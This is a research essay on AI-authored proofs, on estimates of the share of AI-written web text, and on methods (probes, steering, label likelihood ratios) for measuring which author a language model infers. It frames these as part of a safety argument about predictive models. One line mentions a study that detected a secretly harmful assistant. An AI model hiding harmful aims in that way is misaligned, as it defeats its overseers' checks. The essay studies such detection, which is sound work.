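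Finally, people have to trust the checking software. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug was outside the kernel, the small core program that checks proofs. Anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, and Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

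Even with these gaps, formalisation catches errors that human and AI readers miss. In the work for *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper passed several AI reviews before formalisation revealed gaps in two of its arguments.

### Who makes machine-checked proofs now?

When Flyspeck finished in 2014, only a team of people could have produced a formal proof of that size. In September 2026, however, Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant of £1 million for a project to formalise the same theorem.

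Larger projects followed. In October the company Axiom announced a formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills more than ten thousand pages. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) records that it took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines of Lean, with mathematicians and engineers directing AI agents that built on existing work. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean with a four-page note.

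Together with Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat, these three projects contain more than 28 times as much code as Mathlib. But line counts exaggerate AI's share because AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. Within five days of the Riemann proof's release, a rewrite had cut it to about 113,000 lines.

Counting projects gives a less extreme result. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 completed formalisations, of which 70 are labelled "human", 102 "AI" and 39 "mixed". The archive is not a random sample, since AI agents find many of its projects and it accepts only certain licences. AI also wrote the part of the paper that gives this breakdown. If the breakdown is roughly right, AI had some part in two thirds of the projects.

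Publicly available AI models can do this work. AI agents running on them built *Ripple*, a library of checked results about computing with chemical reactions. It has about 768,000 lines, and *Ripple* (2026) reports that people wrote essentially none of them by hand. AI can also write verified programs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input.

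So a new Lean proof is now more likely than not to involve AI, if nothing else is known about it, because the base rate has risen. Its lack of logical errors isn't evidence either way. Every proof that passes the checker is logically correct, whoever wrote it, so among checked proofs the likelihood ratio for correct logic is exactly 1.

The date, library and style of a proof are still evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it. A large formal proof from 2014 is the work of people. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews, and its reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code, so a proof in Mathlib is more likely to be human than one elsewhere. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Proving each repeated piece once and reusing it can shorten a proof. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the shortening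 possible this way, and OpenAI's achieved 31%. People also still write many of the statements that AIs prove. The Riemann proof had no human referees before its release, but it proved a formal statement that experts had written and corrected years earlier.

### What the missing drafts hide

Most of the human work in these studies was a final version that its authors had revised, often after a referee or copy-editor asked for changes. A predictor trained on published documents learns from the result of that process and usually from none of the steps.

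Alharbi found that the earlier versions are hard to recover. The 2026 edition of one large AI conference received 19,814 submissions. The public copy of each accepted paper is the version its authors polished after review, and only they and the organisers can see the revision history. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and recovered just 16. Rejected papers remain public in the form that reviewers read, so a predictor trained on the conference's public papers would learn from revised versions of the stronger papers and unrevised versions of the weaker ones. It might then learn a stronger link between good research and clean writing than really exists.

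A predictor could learn from this that people's writing has few surface errors. If so, it would be less likely to attribute a clean page to an AI. The effect should be weaker for forum posts and comments, which people publish unedited. It also applies little to substantive errors, most of which survive into the final version. A predictor trained on the published record would therefore expect human experts to spell correctly but get a few numbers wrong, and a long paper with neither kind of error would still look unusual.

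## How much new text is written by AI, and is it the most polished part?

In August 2026, AI had written or edited some of the text on about a quarter of crawlable web pages, and probably on between a third and a half of newly published English pages. AI text seems to have fewer spelling mistakes than human text, but the evidence that it has fewer substantive errors is much weaker. AI text is also rarest on the sites most likely to employ editors.

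### The share of the whole web

The largest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text, in all languages, from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web and a main source of training text for language models.

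They ran all the pages through Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled human and AI writing. English pages also went through Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of flagged pages is not the share of AI pages. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of those with AI text and wrongly flags a share $r$ of the others, then the true share is

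$$p = \frac{f - r}{s - r}.$$

In tests, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. If it flagged a hypothetical 25% of a group of pages, correcting for these errors would put the AI-written share at about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction that lets error rates differ by language, length and type of site.

The researchers measured false alarms on 30 web snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, and treated almost every flag as a mistake. A newer commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 of those old pages, which supports this approach. Misses are harder to measure because nobody has labelled the AI text on the open web. The researchers had to rely on test collections, some of them full of text from 2023 models, and Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI text in languages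 other than English.

After correction, 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Most variants of the model gave between 22% and 24%, but one that held the detectors' error rates constant after 2021 gave 27.7%. In a small pilot, the researchers let the false-alarm rate drift freely from one snapshot to the next, and the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and researchers can't tell which from the data alone. The researchers assume that the false-alarm rate changed only once, and both the estimate and the recent acceleration depend on that assumption.

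The share also varies widely between kinds of page. A clean page can be more likely to come from an AI than from a person only if the proportion of human-written pages that are clean is below the starting odds, shown as a percentage in the last column.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text (Visokay and colleagues) | Clean human pages must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.6% | 31% |
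| English only | 32.8% | 49% |
| No English | 17.0% | 20% |
| .com | 29.5% | 42% |
| .org | 14.6% | 17% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 6% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 6% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% | 13% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% | 38% |

"Connected" refers to PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a given site and how important those sites are. The best-connected group includes Harvard, the Internet Archive and the European Union. A Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville rank near the bottom. The two least-connected of the six groups contain about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. The contrast hardly changes when the groups are adjusted to have the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types (11.1% against 26.7%).

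Russell and colleagues audited 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 and found signs of AI in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers, according to Visokay and colleagues.

So AI text is most common where human text is least likely to have had an editor. An error-free page from the dog-walking service is better evidence of AI than one from Harvard, because AI text is more common on sites like the dog-walking service's and unaided human text there is probably rougher. These figures don't cover social media, where many posts are too short to test or behind a login.

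### Why other estimates differ

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated more than three times that share for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

A stricter threshold partly explains the gap between the estimates. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the larger study, and the 10% isn't corrected for AI text the detector missed. For both estimates to be right, the detector would have to miss about 70% of pages with AI text at Pew's settings. Visokay and colleagues also left out the 42% of captured pages that had too little usable text. If Pew flagged no pages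 of that kind, its detector would have to miss only about half. A strict threshold might cause that many misses, but the gap is another reason not to treat 24% as exact.

Estimates for new pages are higher, since many existing pages are older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of the pages in their July 2026 sample that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages have a date, and dated pages may not be typical. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found about the same share, 35%, among newly archived English websites by mid-2025.

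Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that AI writes about half of new English articles. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 55,400 articles through three detectors and found that the share had stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, report an acceleration. A constant share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages. If a fifth of the web turned over each year and half of the new pages were AI-written, a web that was 20% AI-written would be 26% AI-written a year later. But this growth would slow over time, so turnover cannot explain an acceleration. Graphite counted only articles and lists, and AI may now be spreading faster on other pages, such as product descriptions and small businesses' home pages.

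The share of recent pages written by AI is the better base rate for a request for new work. A predictor should assign AI authorship a far higher probability if it dates a document to 2026 than if it dates it to 2015, when AI wrote almost none of the new text.

### From the web to a training set

AI text can make up a larger or smaller share of a predictor's training data than of the web, because developers discard most of what they crawl, give some sources more weight and keep using old snapshots. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a collection of web pages from before 2023 that probably contains very little AI text. If half of a training set came from such a collection and half from the web of August 2026, the AI share would be about 12%.

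Filtering can raise or lower the share of AI text in training data. The training text for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, comes mostly from Common Crawl, but simple rules about things such as web addresses and boilerplate phrases removed 76% of the pool. Suppose 24% of crawled pages contain AI text. A filter that keeps those pages twice as often as human ones raises their share to 39%, and one that keeps them half as often lowers it to 14%.

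Filters of this kind mostly check surface features of text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's snapshots contained 36 of these pages, and one page ended up in FineWeb, a released training set. FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with 98.5% confidence, though its sentences made no sense. AI text that is fluent but wrong should pass even more easily.

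Some filters also make the human text cleaner than its source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, leaves out documents with so many scanning errors that their words look improbable. Removing such documents raises $q$, the share of human texts that are flawless, just as the lack of unrevised drafts does.

Some developers deliberately add AI text to their training data. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project to build Portuguese language models, researchers had three existing models write tutorials, legal summaries, children's stories, email exchanges and worked mathematics to fill gaps where web text was scarce or poor, then filtered the results for quality. If other developers do the same, the AI-written part of a training set may be cleaner than AI text on the web, and in some genres there may be more of it than human text. The leading companies publish too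 little about their training data for outsiders to work out the base rate their models have learned.

### Does AI text have fewer mistakes?

The most direct evidence about spelling over time comes from the peer reviews published by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Reviewers write quickly and no editor corrects their work, so the reviews retain writing habits that editing would remove from a finished paper.

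Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to count typos, misspellings and wrong plurals in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024, because an ordinary spelling checker had raised too many false alarms over mathematical notation. The rate fell 29%, from 7.79 errors per 1,000 words to 5.54. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of reviews with no errors rose from 31.4% to 37.8%. The change between those two years is the most interesting because reviewers for the 2023 conference wrote their reports in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

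Kim and colleagues call this "very soft evidence" that reviewers were using language models, and they say better spelling checkers could also be responsible. Their caution is justified, because the error rate had been falling for years before ChatGPT. They also didn't check how many errors Gemini missed or invented.

Even so, the numbers allow a rough estimate of AI's share. Suppose that AI wrote or corrected a share $a$ of the 2024 reviews and left no errors in them, while the other reviews were error-free as often as in 2023. Then $0.314(1-a) + a = 0.378$, which makes $a$ about 9%. If AI left errors in 30% of the reviews it handled, $a$ would be about 17%. Liang and colleagues based their estimate on changes in how often reviewers used certain words. As *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) recounts, they concluded that language models had probably modified 6.5% to 16.9%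 of the text in AI-conference reviews soon after ChatGPT's release.

The two ranges agree well, perhaps by luck, but on this calculation an error-free review is not strong evidence of AI. On the same assumptions, the chance that AI contributed to an error-free 2024 review was only 25% to 31%. This is because nearly a third of reviewers already wrote without errors before ChatGPT existed, so $1/q$ was only 3.2.

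Errors cluster in these reviews too. If 5.54 errors per 1,000 words fell at random, only about 6% of 500-word reviews would be error-free. The actual share was six times that, so either many reviews were very short or some reviewers were much more careful than others.

The substantive mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues counted in ICLR *papers*, however, became more common over roughly the same period. Chatbots may not be the cause, since papers may also have become longer or more rushed.

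Dolezal and colleagues compared the amount of AI text in each month's new websites with the rate of factually incorrect statements, for 33 months up to May 2025. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer false statements (a correlation of −0.19), but chance could easily have produced that result. With so few months, only a correlation of about 0.34 or more would have been distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also compared months rather than individual pages, and other changes on the web during those years could have hidden a link.

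*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that 4.36% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained significant AI-written text. These articles were less finished than other new articles in at least two ways, with fewer references and fewer links to the rest of the encyclopedia. Today's models could do better, but people who publish an AI's first draft are probably still less likely to take the time to add references.

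Whether AI prose seems polished depends on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared literary passages by people and by AI. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the quality of the human writing by nearly eight to one, while the others leaned towards the AI. After the AI was trained further on an author's books, the trained readers preferred its writing. A request for "polished" work is therefore ambiguous, unlike a request for correct spelling.

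AI text has a recognisable polish. Bestvater and colleagues compared pages from early 2023 with pages from 2026, all published after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes had become about twice as common, and Oxford commas, the ones before "and" in a list, 63% more common. Both are ordinary in professionally edited prose, but they are choices rather than corrections, and a predictor can learn to associate them with AI whether or not the text around them contains mistakes.

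### Human drafts that AI has corrected

All these estimates have to put each text into a category, but many texts fit neither "human" nor "AI". Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% covers text "generated with or revised by" language models, so it includes an essay that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied, if the tidying left enough traces for a detector to find.

Detectors differ in how much AI writing a text must contain before they flag it. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, which had typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Open Pangram also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which AI had written less than a quarter of the words.

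Graphite's detectors rarely found a mixture of human and AI writing. One labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed, and another found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. This might mean that most AI articles are written entirely by AI, but Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) says that many articles now combine human and AI work.

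Desai and colleagues used more informative categories, which record separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. Their test stories included human ideas in AI prose and AI ideas in human prose. The distinction matters because spelling and punctuation depend mostly on who wrote or corrected the final wording, while a wrong figure or a bad argument usually comes from whoever supplied the content. For example, a chatbot asked to fix the grammar of an engineer's report will probably correct the commas but leave a miscalculation in place.

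When people use AI to correct their writing, a lack of surface errors becomes weaker evidence that an AI wrote a text, but stronger evidence that an AI was involved. In an invented example, an AI wrote 20 of 100 business letters and people wrote the other 80 unaided. If 90% of the AI's letters and 30% of the people's have no surface errors, 42 letters are clean, and the AI wrote 18 of those, or 43%. If 20 of the 80 people then run their letters through a chatbot, and this raises their share of clean letters to 90% as well, there are 54 clean letters: 18 by the AI, 18 by people with a chatbot's help and 18 by people alone. The chance that an AI wrote a clean letter has fallen to 33%, but the chance that an AI was involved has risen to 67%.

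These two probabilities are easy to confuse when the published estimates are put into Bayes' rule. A base rate that counts corrected drafts as AI, as the 24% does, gives the probability that AI was involved. The safety argument works better if corrected drafts count as human, which requires a base rate below 24% and a higher $q$.

As more people have chatbots correct their writing, $q$ for surface errors will keep rising and $1/q$ will fall towards 1. In the example, the limit was 3.3 before anyone used a chatbot and 2.2 afterwards, and it would be 1.1 if all 80 people used one. A few people may slow the rise in $q$ by leaving typos in to look human. Correcting grammar barely changes $q$ for substantive errors, so a long report with no mistakes in its facts or calculations should remain unusual for a human author, at least until people routinely have AI check those too.

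## How can we measure who a model thinks wrote a text?

A predictor infers an author from the base rates and likelihood ratios it has learned. These may not reflect the true share of AI text on the web, so researchers have to measure the inference in the model itself. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early example with a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model wrote a short article about jobs and misuse. When the researchers added "This article was written by" after the article, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the title, before the article, it continued with "Sophia".

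A high base rate for AI authors cannot explain the difference, because it would have applied in both places. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up signs of AI in its own prose. They also suggest that ending an article with a line about the author may be typical of AI articles. Because OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, it may have been more likely to describe itself as an AI.

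The experiment also recorded only the most likely continuation. If the model had given "an AI writer" a probability of 5% and divided the other 95% among thousands of human names, none above 2%, it would still have printed "an AI writer". Even "Sophia" is ambiguous, since a well-known humanoid robot has that name.

Researchers can measure three things: the information about the author that they can decode from a model's activations, the author the model names when prompted, and the inferred author, which is the guess that shapes what the model writes next. A model can encode information about an author that it doesn't report, and it can name an author without writing any differently. Only the inferred author matters for the argument about flawless text, because labeling a page "AI" doesn't make a predictor more dangerous if it continues the page exactly as before.

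### Asking the model

We can simply ask the model, but its answers are often inaccurate. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten language models whether they had written various texts. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time, and most of the models scored below that. Some almost never claimed any text, even their own, while others claimed many texts regardless of who wrote them.

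Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had four commercial models judge short German chat messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but they labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI. (The best current models can name authors far more accurately, as Desai and colleagues found.)

A model's one-word answer depends on both the evidence and how much evidence the model requires before it answers "AI". Claude Opus 4.6 rarely answered "AI" because its threshold was much too high. Its confidence ratings still contained useful information, ranking an AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a human one in 69% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the prompt.

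To separate the two, researchers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to "AI" and "human" as the next word after the question. Laubrock's score for each text was

$$s = \log P(\text{AI}) - \log P(\text{human}),$$

averaged over both orders of the two options. The order can matter a great deal. The base model OLMo 2 preferred "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none with the other.

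Laubrock then used d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from the psychology of perception, to describe how well the scores separate the two kinds of text. Take one AI text and one human text at random, and let AUC be the probability that the AI text has the higher score. Then

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 means that the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs, 2 means 92%, and 3 means 98%. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. A general leaning towards "human" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect d′.

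### What six models represented and what they answered

Laubrock's main study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, with their post-trained versions. All the texts were in German. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, and Laubrock cut every message to 25 words. The human newspaper passages came from a local journalist's articles that seem never to have been available in digital form, and GPT-5.4 wrote matching articles from the same facts. For the textbook summaries, Laubrock paired each book's own chapter summaries with ChatGPT's.

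For every model, Laubrock trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and tested them on texts from sources left out of the probes' training data. The table compares the probes with the models' answers to one plain prompt.

| Texts | Human and AI texts | Probes: median d′ | Base models' answers: d′ | Post-trained models' answers: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
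| Chat messages | 61 and 239 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper passages | 38 and 65 | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 119 and 119 | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The median probe ranked about 83% of pairs correctly for the chat messages, 97% for the newspaper passages and over 99% for the textbook summaries. The answers were mostly near chance, and some were clearly below it. When Laubrock used the post-trained Qwen3 model's usual chat format, its d′ on the newspaper passages was −1.30, meaning the AI passage scored higher in only 18% of pairs.

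The probes' success is less impressive because a classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 1.73 on the chat messages and was nearly perfect on the other two collections. A probe may therefore detect little more than which words a text contains, in a form that the model never uses. The same caution applies to *SV-Detect* (2026), which builds a detector from directions in a model's activations that separate human from AI text. Such a detector can be excellent even if those directions have no effect on the model's own writing.

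Post-training made the answers worse on average. With the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by an average of 0.34. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was similar (0.29), but d′ fell with every wording in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

To find out where the change occurred, Laubrock copied internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. Swapping the states at the text's words changed almost nothing from about the middle of the network upwards. Swapping the states after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. In the lower layers of one model, the states at the text's words mattered too.

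A predictor that is simply continuing a document isn't asked who wrote it, so a model's answers to that question may not show which author it infers while writing. Post-training could make those answers worse without changing the inferred author, and good answers wouldn't prove that the model infers the right one.

The answers are probably poor partly because post-training rarely teaches this judgement. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found no request to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The conversations did include 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and post-training greatly improved several models' answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base version of Apertus ranked true and false statements of this kind the wrong way round (−0.88), while its fine-tuned version ranked them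 almost perfectly.

### Base rates and misleading cues

Even a score that ranks texts well may be useless as a probability. In one test, Laubrock told the models that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. Moving from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16, whatever the text. On average, the base models' odds rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 4. For five of the six post-trained models, the factor was between 39 and about 56,000. For one of these five, naming the human share first reduced the factor from about 42,000 to about 270. Part of the gap between base and post-trained models arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme odds overall. Even so, a model's odds of "AI" over "human" as the next word shouldn't be treated as its odds that an AI wrote the text.

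Laubrock also examined which of 34 properties of the chat messages correlated with the models' answers. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. In these messages the reverse was closer to the truth, because the AI was instructed to sound like someone in a group chat. It used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students did. Laubrock tentatively suggests that the models had learned an outdated picture of AI prose as formal and impersonal.

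One of the properties, perfect capitalisation, was close to a measure of surface errors. The students had named it as typical of AI, and people writing in German have many chances to get it wrong because every noun takes a capital letter. But capitalisation was a poor guide to who had written these messages, and the models barely used it. This is weak evidence about longer texts, since even a careless writer will often make no mistake in 25 words.

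The cues depend on the kind of text. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper passages ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, with median d′ values between −0.46 and −0.60. Word-counting classifiers trained on news also reversed the ranking, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than the models. A direction in the activations that a researcher labels "AI author" may therefore represent "AI newspaper article" instead.

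A training experiment showed how such cues can come to dominate a model's answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some runs, also on 1,994 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a German news article.

| Texts | Ordinary conversations only: d′ | With correct labels: d′ | With random labels: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
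| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels for news improved the model's answers about newspaper passages and textbooks but made its answers about chats worse than guessing. The answers about chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained on news, compared with 0.04 after random labels. Probes trained on the chats themselves could still identify who had written them. The model had learned to use the features that distinguish AI news from human news, and it applied them to chats, where they were misleading. The experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's original post-training, so the origin of that decline is still uncertain.

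### Do models recognise their own writing?

Much of the earlier research asked models to recognise their own text, a narrower task than telling AI writing from human writing. Results conflict, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested three models, and without special training all of them distinguished their own outputs from other texts more than half the time. Fine-tuning made them nearly perfect at this, and models that recognised their own text better also rated it more favourably.

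*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition. The models in that study chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it. They may have misunderstood the task, but if a model does attribute the best work to itself, it is associating quality with an AI author, and the argument about flawless text depends on that association.

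*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) shows how easily text length can skew such tests. The chat model was often good at picking its own text from a pair, partly because its texts were longer. When all the texts were trimmed to the same length, it could still distinguish its writing from a person's, though usually less well, but could hardly distinguish it from another AI's. Length also affected the base model's choices, but in the opposite direction: it attributed the longer text to someone else. When the researchers presented one text at a time, the chat model rated its own text as more likely to be its own than the human text in 52% to 66% of pairs, while the base model did so in about 50%.

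Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found that three models' activations differed clearly between their own texts and other texts, but the models' average accuracy when asked about the author of a single text was only 39% to 49%. After the researchers edited the activations, accuracy rose to 66% to 88%. But their method first infers the author from the activations and then pushes the model towards the matching answer. The improvement therefore shows how well the researchers could decode the author, and is weak evidence about whether the models would use that information unaided.

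### Bylines, source tags and labels

We can have the model complete a byline, as in the "AI writer" example, instead of asking it who wrote the text. This also suits a base model, whose training data contains many bylines and few quizzes about authorship. A careful version would compare the total probability of all human names with that of all descriptions of an AI, instead of just taking the most likely phrase.

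A byline shows only who claims to have written a text. People publish AI-written articles under their own names, so a good predictor may predict a human name even on a page that it treats as AI writing. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text tagged with its source, then using the tags a model predicts to infer what source it is predicting. If developers could identify and tag the AI outputs in the training data, the tag a model predicts would be better evidence than a byline. This only works if the tags are accurate, and nobody knows who wrote much of the text on the web.

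Researchers can also reverse the order by putting a label first and measuring how probable the text is after it. For a text $x$, the comparison is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid \text{AI label})}{P(x \mid \text{human label})}.$$

This is the model's version of the log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If we add a few errors to the text and repeat the calculation, the difference between the two results is the weight the model gives those errors. Amram used the same comparison to distinguish a secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one.

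The result can understate the evidence if the model has learned that the labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose it has learned that "AI" and "human" labels are each right 90% of the time. Even if the text itself leaves no doubt that an AI wrote it, the model still gives the "human" label a 10% probability, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

The choice of labels matters too. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked it, as each character in turn, whether it had written them. As the ordinary Assistant, the model answered yes with probability 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. As the pirate, it answered yes with probability 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon, it did so with probability only 0.30 for the pirate's.

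For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether a character claimed a text was how much less the text surprised that character than it surprised the Assistant. G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test in which the Assistant is always the rival author. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model asked who wrote a text may be comparing different candidates from the ones the researcher has in mind.

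Measuring only how predictable a text is, without the comparison, works badly. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tested whether four models' activations could separate their own short news summaries from those by BBC journalists. Without access to the original articles, probes had an AUC of at least 98.6%. Predictability alone had an AUC between 32% and 52%, which is no better than guessing and sometimes much worse. Famous human passages such as the Declaration of Independence are an extreme case. They were very predictable to G.'s model because it had memorised them, yet it correctly denied writing them.

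Comparing labels comes closer to the inferred author than asking the model does, because it uses the model's predictions of ordinary text. But it only shows how the model would write if told who the author was, not how much weight the model gives each author when it hasn't been told.

### Steering the model

Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction that differed between texts their chat model correctly recognised as its own and texts it correctly attributed to people. Adding enough of this direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written almost any text, including a newspaper report about election lawsuits, and subtracting it made the model deny writing almost any text. When they removed the direction, the model claimed under 30% of texts, down from about half. Adding the direction only while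 the model read the text could also change its answer.

So the model used this information when it answered, which a probe alone could not have shown. Laubrock also tried steering. In six of 17 tests of authorship, pushing the activations towards "AI" had more effect than random pushes, and in all six it unexpectedly made the model more inclined to answer "human". Laubrock treats this as a check and not as separate evidence, because at the position where the model forms its answer, the steering direction largely reflects the difference between its answers to the two kinds of text.

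Both studies measured the models' answers about authorship. Karvonen's chess experiment is a better guide to predictive models, because pushing the activations towards "high skill" changed the moves the model played. An equivalent test for text would push the activations towards "AI author" while the model continued a document, then check whether the continuation read more like AI writing. A clear effect would show that this direction in the activations can change the writing, but not that it normally does. To show that, researchers would have to remove the direction and check whether an effect of the document on the continuation disappeared.

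There is some evidence that a model's guess about authorship can affect its writing even when nobody asks who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models implicitly register when the preceding text is their own, and then spread their probability over fewer possible next words. These models can also report that someone else has put words into their reply, but a different mechanism produces that report and operates only just before the model answers. According to G., base models do not recognise when they are producing the text themselves. This evidence does not show that models distinguish human authors from AI authors in the same automatic way, or that errors play any part.

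### An experiment that varies only the errors

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed showing a model an expert and an amateur demonstration of a task and measuring how often it attributes each to an AI. Experts and amateurs differ in much more than their mistakes, so a cleaner experiment would start with several hundred unpublished documents by human experts, which the model could not have memorised. Checkers would correct every error they could find, then make versions of each document with none, one, three or ten of the author's own mistakes restored. One set of versions would contain only surface errors and another only substantive errors. A control set would have the same number of harmless edits, such as swapped synonyms, because editing itself might leave traces.

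The model would then continue each version from the same point, with nothing in the prompt about people, AI or accuracy. Before this step, researchers would check that the model gave the mistakes a lower probability than the corrections, since it cannot infer anything from errors it does not detect. They would keep the continuations short because a long one adds more of the model's own text to the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if a predictor assigns a very high probability to predicting its own output, almost anything it writes counts as a good prediction.

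To estimate the inferred author, researchers would need some feature that is more common in AI writing, such as the em dash. Let $f_A$ be the share of continuations with that feature when a trusted tag says that an AI wrote the document, $f_H$ the share when the tag says that a person did, and $f$ the share with no tag. If the untagged continuations are a mixture of the two kinds, the weight on an AI author is

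$$w = \frac{f - f_H}{f_A - f_H}.$$

Suppose the shares are 50% for AI, 10% for people and 22% without a tag, so $w$ is 30%. If removing the errors raised the untagged share to 26%, $w$ would rise to 40%. Reliably detecting that four-point rise in the untagged share would take about 1,800 independent continuations of each version, which is feasible for small models.

The feature used to measure this must not itself be an error. Someone who has made five typos will probably make more, so a model could continue clean text without errors even if its estimate of whether the author is human hasn't changed. Even em dashes are an imperfect measure, because a clean document may suggest a professional writer, and professionals may use more of them.

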